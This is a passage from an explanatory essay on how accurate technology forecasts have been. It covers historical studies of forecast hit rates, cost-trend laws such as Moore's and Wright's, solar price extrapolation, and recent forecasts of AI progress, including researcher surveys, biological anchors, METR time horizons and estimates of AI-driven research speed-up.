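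Deeper change may come from new companies. Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and Koning, which found that start-ups built around AI are smaller than comparable firms, have fewer layers of management and employ a larger share of engineers. These start-ups are the closest parallel so far to the single-storey factories of the 1920s, which also worked best when owners could build from scratch.

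Productivity figures lag further behind. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) described AI's contribution to productivity as modest and noted that people were already calling this a new productivity paradox. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) still found no effect on the economy as a whole, and noted that this is consistent with either slow diffusion or the first part of a J-curve.

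The method Crafts used for steam suggests that the wait could be shorter for AI. Steam horsepower per worker never grew by much more than 5% a year, so steam had to become a large part of the economy before it added much to growth. If AI systems earned half a per cent of national income and their capacity per worker grew by 50% a year, they would add 0.25 percentage points to yearly growth, more than steam did before 1850. These inputs are illustrative, but they show why a small share of the economy is weaker evidence of a long delay for AI than it was for steam.

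### Could AI reorganise the work itself?

The main argument against using electricity as a guide is that AI may be able to do part of the work of redesigning workplaces around it, which a dynamo could not do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* sets out the case that very capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job as a new employee does, and solve the problems that stand in the way of their own use. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't show they will continue to follow the path of earlier technologies.

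Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the most important limits lie outside AI systems, so better AI can't remove them. A cleverer model doesn't make a drug trial finish sooner if doctors have to wait five years to see which patients survive. OpenAI has sent engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere on fitting AI into their operations, which gives the argument some support. But that is skilled work with software and documents, and AI is getting better at that kind of work.

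How much AI could speed things up depends on the mix of these two kinds of work. Suppose a hospital group needs twenty years to reorganise around AI. Ten of those years go on work that AI could do, such as writing software and redesigning schedules, and ten on clinical trials, licences and negotiations with staff. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the total falls to eleven years, and no improvement in AI alone can bring it below ten. A new software company might need four years of the first kind of work and one of the second. The same AI would cut its total from five years to 1.4.

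Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for hospitals, courts and power grids, and weakest for software and other office work that needs nobody's approval. Most AI research needs no such approval, since a company can reorganise its own laboratory around its models whenever it likes. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but they expect outside limits to hold even then.

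## How accurate technology forecasts have been

Checking every forecast in a set of old ones is a fairer test of forecasting than looking at famous failures such as Minitel. Researchers who have done this report hit rates from 14% to 76%, and much of that range comes from differences in what they counted as a hit.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight judges from industry and universities to rate each prediction from 1 (remarkable and came true) to 5 (baffling), with a 3 for anything that might still happen. About 45 of the hundred had an average rating of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate.

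The judges gave the highest ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers, and the lowest to those of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in the other fields. Albright thinks this is because computing had already been getting steadily cheaper and more powerful by 1967, so a forecaster could see where it was heading.

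Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than 45%. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether they could have meant something weaker by looking at their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They would have bet on those at even money, "give or take a factor of five", or between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the hundred innovations on the first list above 83%. By comparison, untrained people who are 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions tend to be right 70–80% of the time.

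Albright's method is much better at testing whether an innovation arrived than when it arrived. Every item had the same deadline, so an innovation that arrived in 1970 counted the same as one that arrived in 1999, while one that arrived in 2003 counted as a miss.

### Right event, wrong year

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested the timing of 310 forecasts, each of which predicted an event and its date. They counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

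Of the nine features that Fye and colleagues examined, only the forecast's time horizon and method made a significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts that extrapolated from numerical data were the most accurate about when something would happen. Expert panels produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, so they seemed better at predicting whether it would happen. The same group later checked 1,055 forecasts and again found that those based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and that short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

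Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of forecasts at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, drew them from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, including Kahn and Wiener's. They covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. With the same 30% rule, the 423 forecasts in the main analysis divide up as follows:

- 152 (36%) came true on time.
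- 84 (20%) came true too early or too late.
- 187 (44%) had not come true.

About two thirds of the misses were therefore forecasts of events that never happened, and the other third got the timing wrong. Overall, the forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late. The success rate for technology forecasts alone was 37%.

Of forecasts made more than twenty years ahead, 37% were on time, compared with 34% of ten-year forecasts. But the 30% rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, so the similar success rates don't mean that distant events are as easy to date as near ones.

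Mullins also compared forecasting methods. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time and those from expert panels 17%, but nearly all the panel forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. The trend forecasts came from three reports, whose success rates ranged from 20% for one on farming to 68% for one by NASA. There are too few reports to tell whether the methods or the particular reports explain the difference.

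The study's numbers don't support one of its headline findings, that every method beats an uninformed guess. Mullins estimates that random dates would succeed 21% of the time, which is more often than the experts did. The statistical test showed only that the experts were not *significantly* worse than chance. The finding is well supported for numerical trends.

Experts also did badly in a newer study of Japan's Delphi surveys. In these surveys, specialists answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation* describes 647 observations on 167 transport topics since the 1970s. About 25% of the predictions came true. Accuracy fell from 26.4% in the first round to 23.4% in the second, although the second round is meant to improve the estimates.

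### The case for long-range forecasts

The most optimistic result comes from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit for forecasts that were partly right. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles 0.65.

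Kott and Perconti contrast their 76% with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things:

| Study | Sample | Years ahead | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | mostly under 20 | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
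| Mullins | 423 forecasts in six fields | 10 or more | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 36% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–30 | Technology exists anywhere by 2020 | 76% (average score) |

In the military study, a technology passed if anyone in a developed country had tested a finished system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even as an experiment. It didn't matter whether this happened in 1998 or 2019, or whether any army bought the system in quantity. This test is reasonable for a research manager who wants to know what will become possible, but it hardly tests timing. Ignoring timing in Mullins's sample too raises its success rate from 36% to 56%, which closes about half of the gap between the two studies.

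Kott and Perconti repeated their conclusion for NATO in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), putting accuracy at 76% or better, though the figure depends heavily on how accuracy is defined.

### Vague wording and missing forecasts

The RAND report of 1964 predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon. The bazooka had been in service since 1942, so Mullins's researchers assumed that they must have misunderstood the prediction. They had similar trouble with one about general immunisation against bacteria and viruses. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) gives more examples of hard-to-interpret predictions from the same report, such as one that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988. Judges could date this event decades apart, depending on how accurate they think a forecast must be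 to count as reliable.

Even a precise forecast can pass under one rule and fail under another. A 1972 forecast said that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast's date was off by about five years, but it would count as a success under Mullins's rule because 30% of the 28-year forecast period is more than eight years.

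Researchers usually discard the vaguest forecasts, which can raise or lower the accuracy score. Kott and Perconti left out statements such as "growing role of information", which almost any judge would have marked as correct. They also removed caveats, so "possible, if research goes well" became a flat prediction, which penalized careful forecasters. Their list includes two incompatible forecasts, one that electromagnetic guns would be flying on gunships by 2020 and another that there would be none on any aircraft or ground vehicle.

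Forecasts that nobody can check are a larger problem. Mullins started with 761 usable forecasts and could verify only 435. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 20%, if all the others failed, to about 63%, if they all succeeded. It is probably in the lower half of that range, because events that happened tend to leave more evidence than events that didn't.

The choice of which forecasts to score affects how accurate forecasters appear. People remember Arthur C. Clarke's prediction of satellites and forget most of what his contemporaries predicted. Forecasters also tend to do well when they score their own work. The futurist Andy Hines reports on his blog Hinesight that he and his colleagues were about 67% accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. Hines found it sobering to reread Albright's result, which came from independent judges.

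These percentages are also hard to interpret because old forecasts rarely come with probabilities. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly if they claimed 90%. There is also usually no record of what an ordinary educated person would have predicted at the time, which makes it hard to tell whether a forecaster with a high score was skilled or only predicted obvious things.

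None of these scores counts the technologies that nobody predicted. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites mobile phones and computers as successes that surprised even some of the people who built them. A list of a hundred correct forecasts could still leave out the most important invention of the period. Kott and Perconti accept that such a miss is as serious as a false prediction, particularly for an army that faces a weapon nobody predicted.

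The studies have so many flaws that their exact percentages deserve little trust. Comparisons within each study are more convincing because the forecasts were scored in the same way. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that computing and information technology were easier to forecast than most other things. If Albright's explanation is right, a forecaster should look for a steady trend and extend it.

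### Moore's law and Wright's law

Trend extrapolation avoids much of the trouble with wording, because a price in dollars per watt needs little interpretation. Forecasters mostly use two rules.

Under **Moore's law**, progress depends on time. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later revised the rate to a doubling every two years, or about 40% growth a year. In its general form, the law is that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Many forecasts of AI start from the falling price of computing.

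**Wright's law** makes progress depend on experience. In 1936 Theodore Wright studied aircraft factories and found that the cost of building a particular aeroplane fell as the total number built rose, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) recounts. The rule is

cost = a × (total number ever made)^(−b)

where a is the cost of the first unit. If b is 0.32, every doubling of the total cuts the cost by 20%. Wright looked only at improvements in making a fixed design, but people now apply the rule to whole technologies whose designs keep changing.

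Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate. Suppose the total number of solar panels ever made doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls by about 10.6% every year, a constant yearly rate, as Moore's law predicts. If production stops, Moore's law still predicts falling costs, so a government could simply wait for solar power to become cheap. Under Wright's law, the cost falls only if somebody keeps buying panels while they are still expensive.

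In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested these and several other formulas on 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the early part of a technology's record, forecast the rest and measured the error. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law "not far behind", according to their summary, reprinted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). The errors grew faster the further ahead the forecast went.

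We should expect the two laws to forecast about equally well if production usually grows steadily. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law's forecast is badly wrong, the other's usually is too, and in the same direction. So the good record of both laws supports extrapolation in general, but it is weak evidence about whether time or experience causes the improvement.

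### How far ahead a trend is useful

A forecaster also needs to know how wrong the trend could be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, answer this with a simple model:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + a random shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Shocks add up in a random walk, so a breakthrough that halves the cost this year leaves every later cost lower than it would otherwise have been. If costs were instead scattered around a straight line, a lucky year would make no difference to later ones.

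Suppose the forecaster has m past yearly changes and wants to look τ years ahead, and the shocks have a typical size of K. The variance of the error in the log cost is then roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The τ²/m comes from not knowing the true trend, since a small mistake in estimating μ adds to the forecast error every year. More data reduces the second term but not the effect of future shocks.

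Take K = 0.1, meaning shocks of about 10% a year, with ten past changes and a forecast ten years ahead:

1. The variance is 0.01 × (10 + 100/10) = 0.2.
2. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45.
3. A 95% range is 1.96 standard deviations either way, or about 0.88 in logs.
4. Turned back into costs, this is a factor of e^0.88, or about 2.4 either way.

If a product costs $100 today and the trend is a fall of 10% a year, the central forecast for ten years from now is $35, with a range from about $15 to $84. The forecaster can be nearly sure that the product will get cheaper, but not by how much. This range is slightly too narrow, because K also has to be estimated from the same ten data points. Allowing for that widens the factor on either side of the central forecast to about 2.75.

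The range grows quickly with distance. With K still at 0.1, the 95% factors are:

| Years ahead | With 10 past changes | With 30 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 3.1 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by making forecasts from various past dates, using only the data available at the time, and comparing them with what happened next. After they allowed for each technology's own K and for the tendency of one good year to follow another, the errors fitted a single pattern. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. The method's main strength is that it was tested on many technologies, whereas Roodman had only one world economy to extrapolate from.

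The sample is still favourable because it includes only technologies with years of price records, which excludes inventions that never reached the market.

### Solar power as a test

Solar panels have one of the longest price records of any new energy source. In 2013 dollars, a watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. From 1980 onwards, the price fell by about 10% a year on average. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

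The official projections were much more cautious. In 2022 Rupert Way, Farmer and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of solar costs from the large energy models that inform climate policy. The average projected fall in the cost of a solar installation between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6% a year, and the highest was below 6%. The cost fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, it fell by about 80%, compared with 23% in the average projection. Continuing the 10%-a-year trend in panel prices would have given a fall of 65%.

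Solar prices also fell faster than the trend after 2013. Extending the trend by twelve years gives about 23 cents a watt in 2013 dollars, but at the start of 2026 Chinese factories were selling panels for roughly 10 cents, or about 7 cents in 2013 dollars. Solar prices have been more erratic than in the example above, with K nearer 0.15. With that K and 33 years of data, the 95% range is about 7 to 76 cents, so the actual price was at the very bottom of the range. Farmer and Lafond's full model gives a wider range because it allows years of unusually fast price declines to cluster together.

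Projections of solar capacity were even less accurate. In 2009 the International Energy Agency projected in its main scenario that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, and by the start of 2026 it had well over 2,000 gigawatts. The agency points out that its scenarios describe what would follow from existing policies and are not forecasts. But governments kept adding policies, and cheap panels created demand that didn't depend on policy support.

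If solar capacity had kept growing as it did in the 2000s, by almost 40% a year, it would have reached about 4,000 gigawatts by the start of 2026. That projection is too high, but by less than a factor of two. Fast growth eventually slows, though, and within a few years the same extrapolation would have solar panels producing more electricity than the world uses.

Solar is a favorable test of extrapolation because we already know it succeeded. Nuclear power is about as old, but the cost of its electricity in the United States rose by a factor of two or three. For several decades, expert forecasts of that cost were too low by about a factor of three, so extrapolating the trend would have given a useful warning. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without a clear trend. Forecasters could extrapolate without knowing in advance that solar was special, but they needed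 a few decades of prices.

### What a price trend leaves open

In 1958, solar cells powered a satellite for the first time, and the first commercial nuclear plant was two years old. Neither technology had a useful price record, so no one could have used extrapolation to predict which would become cheap. Extrapolation also cannot predict technologies that haven't been invented yet, because they have no past data. Popper's argument about future knowledge still applies to them.

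Even when several versions of a technology exist, it can be hard to predict which one people will choose. In the Japanese transport surveys, forecasts were less accurate for technologies just entering practical use than for those in early research or already spreading. One of the researchers, Alexey Sukharev, suggests that it is difficult to predict which of several similar solutions, such as battery cars and hydrogen cars, will succeed commercially.

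Forecasters also can't tell from the price of solar panels which countries will make them. American laboratories developed the first practical cells, Japan was the largest producer in the early 2000s, and China now makes more than 80% of the world's panels. The world price could have followed much the same path if a different country had become the largest producer.

Trends in performance can also stop because of physical limits or because nobody wants to pay for more. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976, and today's airliners are slower. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) argues that someone in Kahn and Wiener's period who projected the pace of progress in transport, new materials and medicines forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. A forecaster in 1966 had no sure way to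 know which trend would last.

Social effects are even less closely related to what cost curves measure. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and specialists were no more accurate in their own field than anyone else. Kay gives the example of the fully automated grocery shop, which engineers could have built by the 1990s but shoppers didn't want.

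## How forecasts of AI have fared

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true. Early AI researchers became known for such optimism, but since 2016 forecasts of what AI will be able to do have mostly been too cautious.

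### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has run three large surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. For the first, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers replied, 21% of those contacted. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the third survey, with 2,778 researchers. For each survey, these are the years by which the average forecast reached 50%:

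| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became famous and GPT-4 came out. Before that, forecasts may have been moving later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey from late 2019 in which a small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

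The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than the events of 2023 did. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates in the two columns should be close, but they are about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues also asked half the researchers in what year the chance would reach 50%, and the other half what the chance was by a given year. Those asked for a year put machines that can do every task 17 years away, while those asked for a chance put them 34 years away. AI Impacts used the same mix of wordings in both surveys, so wording doesn't explain the 13-year shift between them, but its effect suggests that many researchers had no firm date in mind. Forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average.

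Nobody can yet score the forecast of when AI will be able to do every task, but one of the narrower forecasts has already failed badly. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. An OpenAI model solved one of these, the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics, about three years after the survey. In *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, Linford (2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the computer-checked version. Under the 30% rule that Fye and Mullins used, the forecast would have counted as a hit only if the solution had come between about 2042 and 2058. The researchers had also expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals.

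### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy tried to replace opinion with a calculation. It treats computing power as the main thing that limits AI, and works roughly like this:

1. Guess how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. One guess starts from the computing power of a human brain and the length of the tasks the AI has to learn. Another counts the computation done by all animal nervous systems since they first evolved, which comes to more than 10⁴⁰ operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10²³.
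2. Estimate how quickly the largest training run will grow, as companies spend more and chips get cheaper.
3. Add algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same result from less computation. Computing power adjusted in this way is called effective compute.
4. Find the year in which effective compute passes each guess, and average the results, giving more weight to the more plausible guesses.

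Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how John Crox later compared the growth rates assumed by Cotra, and by Tom Davidson in a 2023 update, with the actual rates from 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

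A simplified version shows how much this matters. Suppose that in 2020 transformative AI needed a trillion (10¹²) times more effective compute than was available. At a constant growth factor *g*, the gap takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(*g*) years to close:

| Growth assumptions | Yearly growth | Gap closes in |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6× | 2042 |
| Algorithms improve by 70% a year | 4.7× | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve by 200% a year | 8.3× | 2033 |
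| All growth rates as measured | 10.7× | 2032 |

The 70% in the second row comes from the study Cotra relied on most. Across the six image-recognition models it covered, from 2012 to 2019, the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, reasoning that narrow problems with clear tests are unusually easy to improve on. Later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where easy gains remain, than on easy tasks. Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part of the model that had received the least thought.

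Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to Cotra's whole method. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he distrusted the guesses about brains and evolution, and he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that the date had to be too late, because if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would find better ones first. No replacement for those methods has appeared, and progress since 2020 has come largely from more computing power and better algorithms for neural networks, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky's conclusion that the date was too late looks right.

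Part of Yudkowsky's objection still stands. Nobody can check how much computation transformative AI needs until it arrives, and that was the guess he distrusted most. Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030, which Astral Codex Ten points out is close to what many people in the field now expect, but this only shows that one forecast matches others. At a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, an estimate of the required computation that was a hundred times too low would make the date about two years too early. If brains are a bad guide, the estimate could be ten billion times too low, which would make the date about ten years too early.

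Holden Karnofsky defends the method on other grounds, arguing in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that its value lies in giving a reasonable range. By that standard, the narrowness of the range is a worse fault than the median. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. Part of the reason is that the model used single values for rates like algorithmic progress instead of a spread of possible values, a flaw that Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, had noticed by 2022.

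### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Unlike the surveys and Cotra's model, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced many forecasts that could be checked within a few years. In it, 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting world events, forecast 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants spent four months trying to persuade each other, with almost no effect on anyone's views.

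By 2025, 38 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened with AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
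| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, in July 2025. Language models improved faster than almost everyone expected, which pushed up all four results, so it is better to count this as one large mistake than as four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening, and the specialists' about 1 in 500.

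The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply sceptical of all new technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The specialists' median was 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but didn't clearly beat the trend rule. This is only weak evidence that trends predict AI well, because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

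The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and opinions about the risk of human extinction, so accuracy on them is little reason to trust someone's longer-range views. More of the questions close in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

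In November 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose 339 members work in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The institute asks them questions about once a month, so their answers can show whether experts changed their minds before an advance or only after it. The AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022 were too far apart to show this.

### Measuring progress in hours of human work

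Most tests of AI become useless once models get nearly everything right. To try to avoid this, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. If a model completes nearly all half-hour tasks, half of the five-hour ones and hardly any that take a week, its time horizon is five hours. That doesn't mean the model itself works for five hours or can replace a person for that long.

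Horizons have grown exponentially, but the rate depends on where the trend starts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours in two years at the slowest of these rates and about 42 hours at the fastest.

In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which METR estimated at 12 hours. Growth at the 2025 rate would raise that from 12 hours in early February to about 65 by the end of December. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains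 that by March the January forecast no longer looked plausible, and the new guess was over 100 hours. The measurements had also become very imprecise. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of the longest tasks in the set at least once.

Greenblatt had earlier made the opposite mistake. He saw fairly good arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but this took about six months longer.

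METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks call for judgement, and models did worse on those. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies train models heavily on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, which may explain why models do worse on tasks that call for judgement.

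AI also looks less capable when measured on work inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At a success rate of 80%, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, horizons on company work would lag the projections by about five doublings, or a little under two years at the 2025 rate. But Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October 2026, so the lag may be getting longer.

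### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. The best score rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, then by about 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in three of the four measures of progress it examined.

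Someone who extended the earlier trend of 6 points a year forward from September 2024 would have predicted a top score of about 144 by June 2026. The best model that month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162. The 18-point gap equals about three years of progress at the old rate.

The newer trend has held up better so far. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI projected a best score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174, according to Epoch AI's bulletin *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. That score was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the interval. A score that high should occur about one time in twenty even if the trend has not changed, so by itself it is weak evidence that progress has sped up again.

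### Has AI doubled the speed of AI research?

Stronger evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

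METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all companies gave 1.4. That lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also close to saturation, and good scores on well-specified tasks may not carry over to other work. Readers can't settle these questions themselves, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted to avoid helping its competitors.

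A doubling of overall progress would mean a much larger speed-up for individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, and the growth rates that Crox used can illustrate it:

1. Training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 46% of progress.
2. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling total progress requires algorithms to improve about 3.2 times as fast.
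3. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so 3.2 times the output takes about ten times the labour.

Cotra's own estimate was also about ten. Anthropic's staff informally gave a similar figure of about twelve for their own speed-up, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment published in 2025, experienced programmers expected AI tools to cut their task time by 24%. The tools made them 19% slower, and afterwards they still believed they had been about 20% faster. Tools have improved a lot since then, and METR (2026) has found signs that newer ones do save time. The estimate of ten also depends heavily on the third step. If labour mattered more than experiments, a smaller speed-up would be enough.

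METR's estimate surprised several of the forecasters who follow AI most closely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The group behind the scenario AI 2027 had moved its dates later and now moved them earlier again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Before METR's report, even the member with the earliest dates had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. Mowshowitz thinks they should have been less surprised, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier.

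### Which questions forecasters got wrong

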